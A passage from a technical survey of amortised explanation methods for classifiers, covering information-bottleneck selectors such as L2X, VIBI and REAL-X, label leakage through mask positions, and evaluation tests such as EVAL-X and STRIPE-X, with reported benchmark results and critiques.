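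Those later tests come from Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, who study captions that do not fit their images. Web data contains many such pairs. M2IB keeps whatever makes the image resemble its caption, so it produces an explanation even when there is no real match to explain. Their tempered information bottleneck, or TIB, has a small network estimate how unreliable each pair is, as a variance σ². With S for the similarity and d for the length of the embedding, the loss for one pair is roughly

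loss = (d/2) log σ² − S/σ² + β KL

where KL is the usual information term. At σ² = 4, similarity counts only a quarter as much as at σ² = 1, so compression prevails and the heatmap fades. The logarithm stops the network from declaring every pair unreliable. The variance also sets the strength of the noise.

Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between heatmaps and the true regions of objects, with accurate captions and with two kinds of faulty ones.

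| Caption | M2IB (%) | Noise-free method (%) | TIB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| Leaves out part of the content | 11.8 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| Changes part of the content | 8.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

TIB gains two to three points in each row, and its results vary about half as much between runs as M2IB's. On web photographs with their original captions, keeping the important part raised the similarity for 41.2% of images with TIB and 37.2% with M2IB.

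It is less certain that the gain comes from recognising bad captions. When Huang and colleagues gave every pair the same variance, the share of pairs with rising similarity fell by 4.2 points for accurate captions and by 4.1 for changed ones. Adjusting the noise to each pair therefore seems to help even when the caption is accurate. Reversing the estimates, so that reliable pairs counted as unreliable, did more than twice as much damage for changed captions as for accurate ones, which suggests that the variance partly tracks mismatch. Huang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite accurate captions in vaguer words. The variance for these captions fell during optimisation, while it stayed high for captions with changed content.

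## Can a second network learn to select what suffices?

A method that fits a mask by optimisation must repeat the optimisation for every input. An amortised selector, like the readout version of Information Bottleneck Attribution, trains once and then produces a mask for each new input in a single pass. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, built an early selector for image classifiers.

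"Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers" defines the smallest sufficient region of an image as the smallest one that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest one whose removal prevents a confident classification. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region is a fragment with parts of one face and its whiskers, and the classifier still gives "seal" a probability above 90%. The destroying region is much larger, because it has to cover all the evidence for seals.

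Their selector looks for a mask M that does well on both counts, by minimising

loss = λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − log f_c(M x + (1 − M) a) + λ₃ f_c((1 − M) x + M a)^λ₄

Here f_c is the probability that the frozen classifier gives to class c, and a is a replacement image that shows through wherever the mask is low. TV adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which keeps the mask smooth, and AV is the average mask value, which keeps it small. The third term rewards sufficiency, and the last penalises any probability the classifier still gives to c after the selected region is removed.

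Every replacement image adds evidence. For example, a green patch can look like grass and raise the probability of "giraffe". Dabkowski and Gal therefore draw a new replacement each time, so that the selector can't adapt to a particular one. Half the time, the replacement is a strongly blurred copy of the photograph. Otherwise, it is a random colour with noise.

The selector is a U-Net that receives the image and a class. At first its masks didn't depend on the class and always covered the main object. To prevent this, Dabkowski and Gal gave it a false class 30% of the time and in those cases applied only the penalty on the mask's size, so an empty mask had the lowest penalty. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a similar selector that receives only the image, since people often want an explanation when they don't know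 the correct label.

The trained selector handles more than a hundred images per second, while fitting a single mask normally takes more than a hundred steps. For ResNet-50, a box drawn around the selected region failed to match the object in 36.7% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 34.3% for a VGG network trained on the correct boxes. Like the earlier bounding-box tests, this test measures only how well the region matches where people see the object.

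### Selecting a fixed number of parts

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, set the number of selected parts in advance. Their method, L2X, looks for the k parts of each input that have the highest mutual information with the classifier's output. Computing this directly would require the distribution of the output given only those parts, which is out of reach for a typical classifier. L2X therefore trains another network, the approximator g, to predict the output from the selection. The loss for one input is

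loss = −Σ_y f_y(x) log g_y(x ⊙ z)

where z is a mask of zeros and ones, and x ⊙ z is the input with zeros in place of the discarded parts. By the same argument as for the label decoder in the deep variational bottleneck, g can only underestimate the information in the selection. The selector and the approximator train together. The classifier only supplies the target probabilities f_y(x), so the method needs no gradients from it and works for any kind of model.

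Choosing k parts is a discrete step and would block the gradients to the selector. L2X replaces it with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation:

1. The selector gives each part i a probability p_i, and these add up to 1.
2. For each part, draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and compute G_i = −ln(−ln u_i). Add this noise to ln p_i.
3. Apply a softmax with temperature τ, c_i = exp((ln p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ln p_j + G_j)/τ).
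4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k lists of values. The mask value for each part is the largest of its k values.

With this noise, part i has the highest sum in step 2 with probability exactly p_i. Picking the highest sum would therefore sample each part with the right probability, and the softmax is a smooth version of picking the highest.

Suppose three parts have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The sums are −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24, so the second part gets the most weight. At τ = 1, the softmax gives 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14. At τ = 0.1, the temperature Chen and colleagues used, the second part gets more than 0.9999. A lower temperature brings the mask closer to selecting a single part, but the values of the other parts never reach zero.

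Two draws can pick the same part, so the procedure selects at most k parts. After training, L2X stops sampling and keeps the k parts with the highest scores.

### Adding an information penalty

VIBI, the variational information bottleneck for interpretation, extends L2X with a penalty. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, start from the bottleneck objective

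I(t;y) − β I(x;t)

where x is the input, y the classifier's output and t = x ⊙ z the selection. The parts are units that a person can recognise, such as words, sentences or patches of an image. The selector scores each unit, the Gumbel-softmax relaxation samples k of them, and an approximator q predicts the classifier's output from the result. The training loss is

loss = −Σ_y f_y(x) log q(y | x ⊙ z) + β KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

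where p(z|x) is the selector's distribution over masks and r(z) is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the input. With β = 0, this is L2X.

Bang and colleagues use a film review that repeats the word "great" many times to explain why they don't rely on k alone. The selections "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" both contain two words, so a limit on k treats them alike. They argue that "great, great" has more mutual information with the review, so penalising that information would favour the less repetitive selection.

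Counting words differs from counting information, but the example seems to support the opposite conclusion. A reader who has seen one "great" learns little from another, so the repetitive selection should carry fewer bits about the review, and a penalty on bits would favour it. If "thought-provoking" is selected instead, it should be because the other term, I(t;y), rewards additional evidence about the prediction.

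The penalty in the training loss doesn't measure the information in the words anyway. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019), an earlier version of the paper with a supplement, derive it from the bound

I(x;t) ≤ I(x;z) + H(x)

and then replace I(x;z) with the KL term, which is at least as large. But a selection can never contain more information about a review than the review itself does, so I(x;t) is at most H(x) whatever the selector does. Lowering I(x;z) therefore doesn't force I(x;t) down. What the penalty limits is how much the selected positions depend on the input. Two positions with given probabilities cost the same whether they hold "great" twice or two different words.

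### Results on film reviews and digits

Bang and colleagues explained an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 87% accuracy, and a small convolutional network for MNIST with 97% accuracy. They measured fidelity, the percentage of inputs on which the approximator gives the same label as the classifier.

The table compares VIBI at β = 0.1 with L2X and with LIME and SHAP, which approximate the classifier around each input with a simple linear model. The relaxation produces a soft mask, in which the discarded parts keep small nonzero values, while a hard mask sets them to zero.

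| Selection | LIME | SHAP | L2X, soft mask | VIBI, soft mask | L2X, hard mask | VIBI, hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 1 sentence | 72.7 | 49.5 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| IMDB, 5 words | 75.6 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| IMDB, 3 groups of 5 words | 67.9 | 49.1 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| MNIST, 4 patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 60.9 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
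| MNIST, 6 patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 63.7 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 51.1 | 70.1 |
| MNIST, 10 patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 70.5 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 83.5 | 93.3 |

VIBI and L2X do about equally well with soft masks. Both usually beat LIME and SHAP on the reviews, although LIME does best with five words. On the digits, SHAP comes close to both. Each method is scored using its own approximator, and a deep network can imitate a classifier better than a linear model can, so this is partly a comparison of approximators.

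Hard masks test a selection better than soft masks. With four patches, VIBI's score drops from 94.8% with soft masks to 77.5% with hard masks, so much of the soft-mask score must depend on faint traces of the patches that the explanation leaves out.

VIBI beats L2X on hard masks in most settings. Bang and colleagues attribute this to its penalty, but the results in their supplement make that less convincing. With six patches, fidelity is 51.1% at β = 0, 85.8% at β = 0.001 and 70.6% at β = 0.01. With four patches, it is about 65% at all three values and 77.5% at β = 0.1. A penalty is unlikely to have such an irregular effect, and these are the best of three runs, so differences between training runs may explain much of VIBI's advantage.

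Soft-mask fidelity also stays high when the penalty is extreme, at 95.3% for β = 100 with four patches. At this penalty, each bit of information the selection carries about the image adds 100 bits to the loss, while knowing the digit can reduce the loss by at most about 3.3 bits. A well-trained selector should therefore choose almost the same way for every image, so the high score can't be due to a good choice of patches.

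Bang and colleagues also showed people five words from each review and asked whether the review was positive, negative or neutral. The answers matched the classifier's label for 44.7% of VIBI's selections, 35.6% of L2X's and 33.8% of LIME's. But most of VIBI's advantage came from fewer "neutral" answers, evidently because its words sounded more emotional. When people chose positive or negative, they agreed with the classifier less often for VIBI (57%) than for L2X (65%) or LIME (66%).

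In a third application, Bang and colleagues used the selections to help decide when to trust a classifier that predicts which immune receptors bind to which protein fragments. The classifier found 79% of the binding pairs in its own database, but only 40% in another one. For pairs in the new database, its scores were higher when VIBI selected the same amino acids as in a known receptor for the same fragment. They conclude that a positive prediction is safe to follow in such cases. But the new database contained only pairs that bind, so the test couldn't show how often false positives also have matching selections.

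### Sufficient for which network?

In the fidelity tests, the classifier labels the whole input, and the approximator labels only the selected parts. A fidelity of 77.5% therefore means that four patches are often enough for a network trained on such selections to match the classifier's label. The original classifier might give a different label if it received the same four patches on a black background.

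The approximator can also learn to use evidence that the classifier ignores. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), L2X's information-theoretic interpretation holds only when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones given the whole input and the approximator's equal the true ones given only the values of the selected parts.

Nothing in joint training makes the approximator meet that condition. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes L2X as a selector and a predictor, here called the approximator, that together mimic a fixed classifier. The loss depends only on how well the pair mimics the classifier, so the selector can do the classifying and pass the result to the approximator.

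### How a selection can give the label away

Suppose a selector may keep only one pixel of a photograph. It classifies the animal and keeps the top left pixel for every cat and the top right pixel for every dog. The approximator soon learns that a pixel in the top left means "cat", and it predicts perfectly without using the pixel's colour. This is called leakage because the label reaches the approximator through the choice of position.

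An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so choosing one position can carry log₂ 50,176, or 15.6, bits, which is more than the 10 or so needed to name one of 1,000 labels. On MNIST, there are 211,876 ways to choose four of the 49 patches, so the choice can carry 17.7 bits, while naming a digit takes 3.3.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that joint training favours such codes. Their proof covers selectors that keep or drop each part of the input separately, with a penalty that grows with the number of parts kept. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many parts as labels, the best solution never keeps more than one part. When the input leaves the label uncertain, different selections can encode different label probabilities.

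They also found a code in practice. L2X, limited to one pixel, classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy. A single pixel's value can't give that accuracy, because a pixel that is either black or white divides the images into only two groups, and predicting one digit for each group would be right about 20% of the time at best.

VIBI's penalty limits how much the selected positions depend on the input, so it does restrict this channel, but at β = 0.1 it is too weak to prevent a code. If the positions encode one of ten digits, the KL term is at least 3.3 bits. That could add as little as 0.33 bits to the loss, while the code could reduce the prediction error by up to 3.3 bits. When β is below 1, a code therefore still lowers the loss, just as copying the label lowers the information bottleneck's loss. Bang and colleagues didn't test for leakage, so it is unclear how much of VIBI's fidelity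 depends on leakage.

A selection can also leave out part of the evidence while keeping values that matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate image, then pass on only that image. The kind of image indicates to the approximator whether the level was normal, but someone reading the explanation wouldn't learn that troponin mattered. Jethani and colleagues call such inputs control flow features, and they proved that joint training favors omitting them.

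### Training the predictor on random masks

Their method, REAL-X, prevents the predictor from inferring the label from which parts the selector keeps. It trains the predictor on random masks that keep each part with probability one half, regardless of the input. The mask then carries no information about the label, so the predictor has to learn from the values of the parts. The selector learns to choose parts from which this predictor can identify the label, with a penalty on the number of parts chosen. EVAL-X uses the same kind of predictor to check the selections of other methods.

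The table gives results on MNIST, where a network that sees whole images reaches 97.8%. INVASE is another jointly trained method. BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X that Jethani and colleagues included as a control.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
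| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative. Their own predictors are about equally accurate, but EVAL-X is 30 points more accurate on REAL-X's selections than on BASE-X's. BASE-X used very few pixels, or none, to signal some digits, such as 1 and 7.

EVAL-X may score small selections too low. Its training masks keep half of MNIST's 784 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of only 14, so it almost never trains on a handful of pixels. A low score can therefore result from either an uninformative selection or this lack of training. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X agreed well with separate models trained for each subset of features, but nobody could train a model for every subset of 784 pixels. This uncertainty matters little for L2X, since one pixel could not identify the digit anyway.

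On three synthetic datasets with one control flow feature each, REAL-X selected that feature for every input. L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on one dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Avoiding leakage can therefore make a selection less minimal.

Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank each method's selections from 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The radiologists didn't know any code hidden in the choice of regions, so they could judge only what the regions showed.

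### Can a selector fool the evaluator?

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, objected that EVAL-X is easy to game. The only information they used from the classifier was its label for each film review. They then selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X was right on 83.7% of reviews with ten words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. They count a drop of more than 10% as a sign of leakage, so these selections passed.

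A selector with access to EVAL-X needs only one word for this deception. It can try each word in the review and keep one that makes EVAL-X return the desired label. Hsia and colleagues also did this without access, by training four imitations of EVAL-X and combining their votes, but they needed about 50 words to pass the evaluation.

The ten typical words differ from a corner pixel because their meaning is evidence about the label. But if a review contains both praise and complaints, and the classifier has decided that it is negative, this method selects only complaints. The selection makes the review look more clearly negative than it is, and the classifier may have relied on other words. EVAL-X tests whether the selected values predict the label, which does not establish that the classifier used them.

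### A formal definition and a stricter test

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned leakage into a precise condition. Let v be the selected positions, a the values found there, and E_v the event that the selector chose exactly these positions. The selection leaks if

P(y | x_v = a, E_v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

for selections that occur with positive probability. In other words, it leaks if knowing that the selector chose these positions reveals something about the label beyond what their values do.

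One of their examples uses three fair random bits, a, b and c. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. A selector keeps a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never keeps c. Suppose it keeps a = 1. Across all inputs with a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because half the time it depends on b. But the selector keeps a only when c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9, and this difference is leakage.

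EVAL-X does not penalise this enough. It scores a selection by the average of log P(y | x_v = a), which is −0.44 for this selector in natural logarithms. A selector that always keeps c can't leak, but it scores −0.69 because c alone gives no information about the label. Puli and colleagues proved that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never leaks. However, when a size limit puts that score out of reach, a leaking selection can score higher than one that does not leak.

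Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a measure of leakage:

score = average of log P(y | x_v = a) − α × average of I(E_v; y | x_v = a)

The mutual information is zero exactly when nothing leaks. To estimate it, they train another network to predict whether the selector would choose v, with and without knowledge of the label. In the three-bit example, the mutual information is 0.10 nats, so with α = 20, the value they use throughout, the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. A selection without leakage can't score below minus the entropy of the label, which is −0.69 for two equally likely labels, so a lower score is a sign of leakage.

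The test used images made of four patches. The two patches on the left show a colour, and each patch on the right shows a cat or a dog. The colour determines which of the two animal patches gives the image its label.

| What the selector keeps | Leaks? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower right animal | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
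| Only the animal that counts | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best suggests the predicted label | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position names the label | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X gives the pure position code a low score, but it scores the other two leaking selections higher than the non-leaking choice of a fixed animal. STRIPE-X scores all three leaking selections below −0.69.

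Puli and colleagues then limited REAL-X to a single patch, which was too little to show all the evidence. On every image, the selector used the colour to choose the animal that mattered for the label, but kept only the animal and left out the colour. Training on random masks had prevented it from using an arbitrary code, but did not prevent this omission. This training is therefore least reliable as a remedy under a tight size limit, which a search for minimal inputs imposes.

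They also tested Llama 3, a large language model, on short texts that said "My day was" followed by one adjective and "the movie was" followed by another. Each text ended with either an instruction to swap the two adjectives or a phrase that left them as they were. The model had to judge the film and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the closing phrase. Its five most common selections had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, below the limit of −0.69.

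Both terms of the score come from trained networks, and errors in those networks can make an honest selection score poorly or hide a leak. An honest selection is guaranteed to score higher than a leaking one only if α is large enough for the pair being compared, and smaller leaks require a larger α. At α = 20, a leak of 0.005 nats lowers the score by only 0.1.

A user also has to choose between the correct labels and the classifier's own. Puli and colleagues point out that with the correct labels, the test measures what predicts the label in the data. Learning about a classifier requires labels from that classifier. Even then, P(y | x_v = a) averages over the inputs in the data that share the selected values. Sarpong and Commey note that this average matches the result of filling the gaps independently of the kept values only when the features are independent. A selection can therefore pass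 the test and still not be enough for the classifier when the discarded parts are replaced with grey.

### Which designs are exposed?

A selector can signal the class through an arbitrary code in the positions it selects, but only if the predictor can learn that code. The predictors in L2X, VIBI and INVASE can learn it because they train on the selector's own choices. SimpleBits has to guard against collapsing each class into one picture, a problem with the same cause. Training a new predictor on the finished selections doesn't help, because it can learn the code too.

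A selector can't use a pixel in the top left corner to mean "cat" if the classifier is frozen, because the classifier never learned that code. But the selector can still exploit the way the classifier already responds to unusual patterns. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, yet stops the classifier from recognising the cat. A mask could add evidence for a label in the same way. Their smoothness penalty and random replacement images make such patterns harder to produce, and they expect a selector that serves all images to find them less easily than an optimiser working on one image, but they don't claim that any of this rules the patterns out.

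A mask of only zeros and ones can't contain faint patterns, but the selector still controls the outline of what it keeps. It could cut the shape of a cat out of a carpet, and a classifier that recognises silhouettes might respond to the shape. If a picture shows several animals, the selector could also keep whichever one produces the desired label. Both are possible even if the classifier isn't trained any further.

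A compressor that redraws the image has the most freedom because it can set every pixel. Pfeiffer and colleagues used this freedom when they trained a decoder to mislead a frozen sentiment classifier. Tests such as STRIPE-X compare a selection with the original values at the same positions, so they don't apply directly to redrawn images, which may contain none of those values.

Giving the selection to the classifier is a useful check, but the classifier's response to fragments may have little to do with how it handles whole inputs. Hsia and colleagues demonstrated this with a wrapper around a film-review classifier. The wrapper leaves predictions on whole reviews unchanged, but it reports complete confidence in the label when it detects a selection and removes that confidence when it detects a review without the selected words. A combined score for the two tests, which can't exceed 1, rose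 from 0.14 to 0.78 on average, and even randomly selected words scored 0.77.

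## What changes when compressor and classifier train together?

A classifier trained only on whole inputs may respond to fragments in ways that reveal little about its normal behaviour. Training it together with the compressor, on the fragments the compressor produces, removes this problem. But joint training also produces a new network that has learned to work from less input, and the explanation then describes that network rather than the existing one, as it would if the classifier were kept frozen.

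*EXP-CAM* (2025), an example of the frozen approach, describes a U-Net trained to produce a binary mask for a photograph while keeping a frozen classifier's internal activations and output close to those for the original. In one photograph of a dog, about 5% of the pixels remained, and ResNet-18's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The result concerns an existing network that anyone can examine further. But that network was never trained on photographs with 95% of the pixels missing, and the doubled confidence suggests that it responds differently to the fragment than to the original.

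Joint training includes reduced inputs in the classifier's training data. It can also guarantee that the prediction doesn't depend on the discarded values, if the classifier receives only the reduced input and that input doesn't leak information about them. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* makes a similar argument against methods such as Information Bottleneck Attribution, which add noise to networks that were trained without it.

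Joint training cannot explain a classifier that is already in use. Suppose a hospital suspects that its X-ray classifier relies on a marker in the corner of the film. A jointly trained replacement that works from the lungs alone might be safer, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether the old classifier relied on the marker.

### A network that marks its own sufficient subset

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues train a classifier to return a sufficient subset along with each label. They propose this method, sufficient subset training, partly because such subsets are hard to search for afterwards. For an input with n parts, they prove that guaranteeing a subset at most n^(1−ε) times as large as the smallest one is NP-hard for any ε above 0, under both baseline and probabilistic removal rules. The whole input is at most n times as large as the smallest subset, so an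 efficient search can guarantee hardly anything better than returning the whole input. This result still applies to the trained classifier, which returns a subset quickly but with no guarantee that it is minimal.

The classifier gets an extra output layer with a value s_i between 0 and 1 for each input part. Training then works as follows:

1. Pass the input x through the network to get label probabilities and the values s_i. The parts whose value is at least 0.5 form the subset S.
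2. Keep the values of x on S and replace all the others, which gives a masked input x_S.
3. Pass x_S through the same network and compare the result with the label from step 1.

With h for the label probabilities, y for the correct label and ŷ for the network's own top label on the whole input, the loss is

loss = ℓ( h(x), y ) + λ ℓ( h(x_S), ŷ ) + ξ Σ s_i

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. The middle term, the faithfulness loss, rewards sufficiency, and the last term rewards small subsets. Because the middle term uses ŷ, the subset has to preserve the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

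The replacement values in step 2 determine which kind of sufficiency the network learns. A baseline rule uses fixed values, such as black pixels or the mask token, and a probabilistic rule uses random ones. For a robust rule, Bassan and colleagues run an adversarial attack. The attack randomly changes the parts outside S, then adjusts them step by step in the direction that most increases the loss, keeping every value within 0.12 of the original. The network trains against the most harmful change the attack can find. Passing the attack doesn't prove robust sufficiency, because the attack may miss a harmful change.

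The network still makes its ordinary prediction from the whole input. The subset is meant to be enough to reproduce that prediction, but the network may also have used the rest of the input, so the guarantee described above doesn't apply.

The table compares the method, under the robust rule, with three searches that work on ordinarily trained classifiers. Anchors searches for parts of the input that preserve the label when the rest varies at random. SIS is Carter and colleagues' method, and gradient search fits a mask to each image. Size is the percentage of the input kept, and faithfulness is the percentage of test images whose label survives the attack.

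| Method | MNIST, size | MNIST, faithfulness | CIFAR-10, size | CIFAR-10, faithfulness | ImageNet, size | ImageNet, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 | 97.51 | 20.88 | 86.47 | 20.29 | 88.94 |
| SIS | 2.35 | 98.08 | 0.87 | 84.64 | 0.15 | 77.32 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 | 97.56 | 60.70 | 92.41 | 78.97 | 90.92 |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.42 | 99.28 | 12.99 | 90.43 | 0.46 | 80.88 |

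On MNIST, sufficient subset training finds the smallest and most faithful subsets. On the photographs, SIS finds smaller subsets, but they fail more often, and gradient search finds more faithful subsets, but they are several times larger.

The comparison favours the trained subsets because only their network was trained against the attack. Adversarial training makes a network resistant to small changes in general. On the usual scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of 0.12 leaves a digit easy to read, so a resistant network might keep the label with no pixels held fixed. The 1.42% on MNIST, about 11 pixels, is therefore poor evidence that those pixels contain the information that identifies the digit. Running the same attack with an empty subset would show how much holding them fixed helps to preserve the label.

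The other removal rules gave very different sizes on MNIST. With black as the filler, the network kept 23.69% of the pixels and was faithful on 96.52% of images. With random filler, it kept 0.65%, or about five pixels, and was faithful on 99.11%. Bassan and colleagues suggest that a fixed filler biases the network towards unnatural inputs. The five-pixel result is harder to explain. The values of a few well-chosen pixels may identify many digits, but the same network selects the pixels and classifies the digit from them, so it could also have learned a code in which a different group of border pixels stands for each digit. Border pixels that are always black would stand out against random greys.

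For text, Bassan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on film reviews and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. With the mask token as filler, the method kept 28.96% of each review with 98.05% faithfulness. SIS did about as well on an ordinary classifier, keeping 22.57% with 97.89% faithfulness. On SNLI, the method's subsets were far more faithful than those from SIS (95.88% against 49.29%), but three times as large.

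With random words as filler, the method kept 49.7% of each review and 53.69% of each sentence pair, both suspiciously close to half. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues found that the subset size approaches 50% when the size penalty is very weak, probably because the values s_i start scattered around the 0.5 threshold and hardly move. The text subsets may therefore be sufficient mainly because they are large.

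### Masking an image with noise before classification

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, place the mask in front of the classifier. A U-Net draws a mask M, and the classifier, a ResNet-18, receives

x̃ = M x + (1 − M) n

where n is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image x. The classifier also processes the original image in a separate pass, so it gives two predictions.

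Both networks train on the sum of five loss terms with equal weights. Two are the classification losses for the masked and the original image. A third penalises differences between the classifier's internal representations of the two images, and a fourth keeps the mask smooth. The fifth controls how much of the image the mask keeps.

This fifth term pushes the mask values toward a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5, which puts most values near 0 or 1 and has an average of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The loss fits a beta distribution to each mask and adds its KL divergence from this target. Formby and colleagues avoid a simple penalty on the average mask value because the U-Net could reduce it by dimming the whole image evenly.

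This produces selective masks but doesn't minimise how much they keep. Even if 5% of an image were enough, a mask that kept only 5% would be further from the target than one that kept 29%, so the loss would penalise it more. In practice the masks kept more than the target, with an average mask value of about 0.5 over 500 ImageNet photographs.

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 labelled 70.22% of images correctly, while the jointly trained one reached 69.76% on original images and 68.02% on masked ones. Accuracy dropped more on CIFAR-100, from 75.47% to 73.81% on original images and 67.04% on masked ones. Without the fifth term, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.92% on both original and masked images, but the masks were almost uniformly white. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from making the masks selective.

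Formby and colleagues also pasted ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds. The ordinary classifier labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion, for example. Accuracy on these pictures was 57.23% for the ordinary classifier, 57.31% for the new one without masks, and 59.97% with masks. The masks evidently remove some misleading background, but the gain is less than three points, so a lot of it probably remains. On a collection of naturally misleading photographs, all three scored about 2%.

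The masked prediction comes close to the guarantee joint training can offer, since the classifier receives only x̃, but some information about the discarded regions still gets through. A mask value of 0.3 mixes a faint copy of the original into the noise, and the noise has the brightness and contrast of the whole image. The U-Net also processes the whole image, so the outline of the mask can leak the label.

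There is no guarantee for the unmasked prediction. Formby and colleagues suggest comparing it with the masked prediction and looking more closely at images where the two differ, because something outside the mask must have influenced the unmasked one. When the predictions agree, the kept regions are enough for the label, but the classifier may have used other regions when it had the whole image. As a rough check, Formby and colleagues added pixels to a noise image in order of their mask values. The resulting insertion score was 57.46, hardly different from the 57.20 they got by covering one square at a time and ranking the squares by the drop in probability.

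The method worked worst on an easy task, labelling ultrasound scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.80% with an ordinary classifier to 95.24% on masked scans. But the masks often removed the black surroundings and kept the centre of the scan, which gives a radiologist very little information. The black area was so large that removing it satisfied the term that controls the mask. Formby and colleagues also suspect that an easy task gives the U-Net too weak a training signal, because the classification loss is already low. They expect the method to work better on distinct objects than on textures or diffuse patterns.

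### Replacement values that don't give the selection away

The choice of filler also affects whether joint training hides features that matter. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. If the filler is always 0, a selector can discard the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that 0 means warm. Predictions stay accurate, but the explanations for warm days omit the temperature even though it always matters.

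The new method mixes each feature with a random value of that feature from the data, so a discarded temperature looks like an ordinary one. This lets the selector and the predictor train together, whereas REAL-X has to train its predictor separately. In synthetic data with a feature that works like the temperature, INVASE marked that feature as important for about 51% of inputs, L2X for about 58%, and the new method for 100% in the median run. The new method's rate stayed above 99% when all pairs of features had a correlation of 0.9.

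Ellinson and colleagues draw each replacement independently, so a predictor could learn to detect combinations that never occur in real data. They argue that this is hard to learn, and their tests on tables of numbers support that. It may be easier to learn with photographs, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike and independently drawn ones would stand out.

### Bits for each feature

All of these methods choose parts for one input at a time. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, instead measure how many bits a network needs from each feature across a whole dataset. Their distributed information bottleneck gives every feature x_i its own encoder, which turns the feature into a noisy code u_i. A prediction network then combines the codes in any way it likes. The loss is

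loss = −log q(y | u₁, …, u_n) + β Σ KL( p(u_i|x_i) ‖ r(u_i) )

with q for the prediction network and r for a standard Gaussian. This is the loss of the deep variational bottleneck with a separate penalty for each feature. Training starts with β near zero and raises it until no information gets through, so a single run produces a whole series of networks that use less and less.

Separate encoders prevent the trivial solution that Kolchinsky and colleagues found for the ordinary bottleneck, which is to copy the label. In the majority vote of three random bits, the encoder for the first bit doesn't receive the other two, so it can't compute the vote. For the same reason, the encoders can't select two bits that agree, so this method can't find a minimal subset for an individual input such as 111.

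Murphy and Bassett's main example is a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 12 variables describing the date, time and weather. The output is a number, so squared error replaces the classification loss. The table shows which differences the encoders preserved as the total number of bits grew.

| Total bits | What the network could tell apart |
|---|---|
| 2 | Commuting hours, the middle of the night and all other hours; hot and cold |
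| 4 | Also morning and evening commuting; working days and days off |
| 8 to 16 | Nearly every hour; finer steps of temperature; winter and the warmer seasons |

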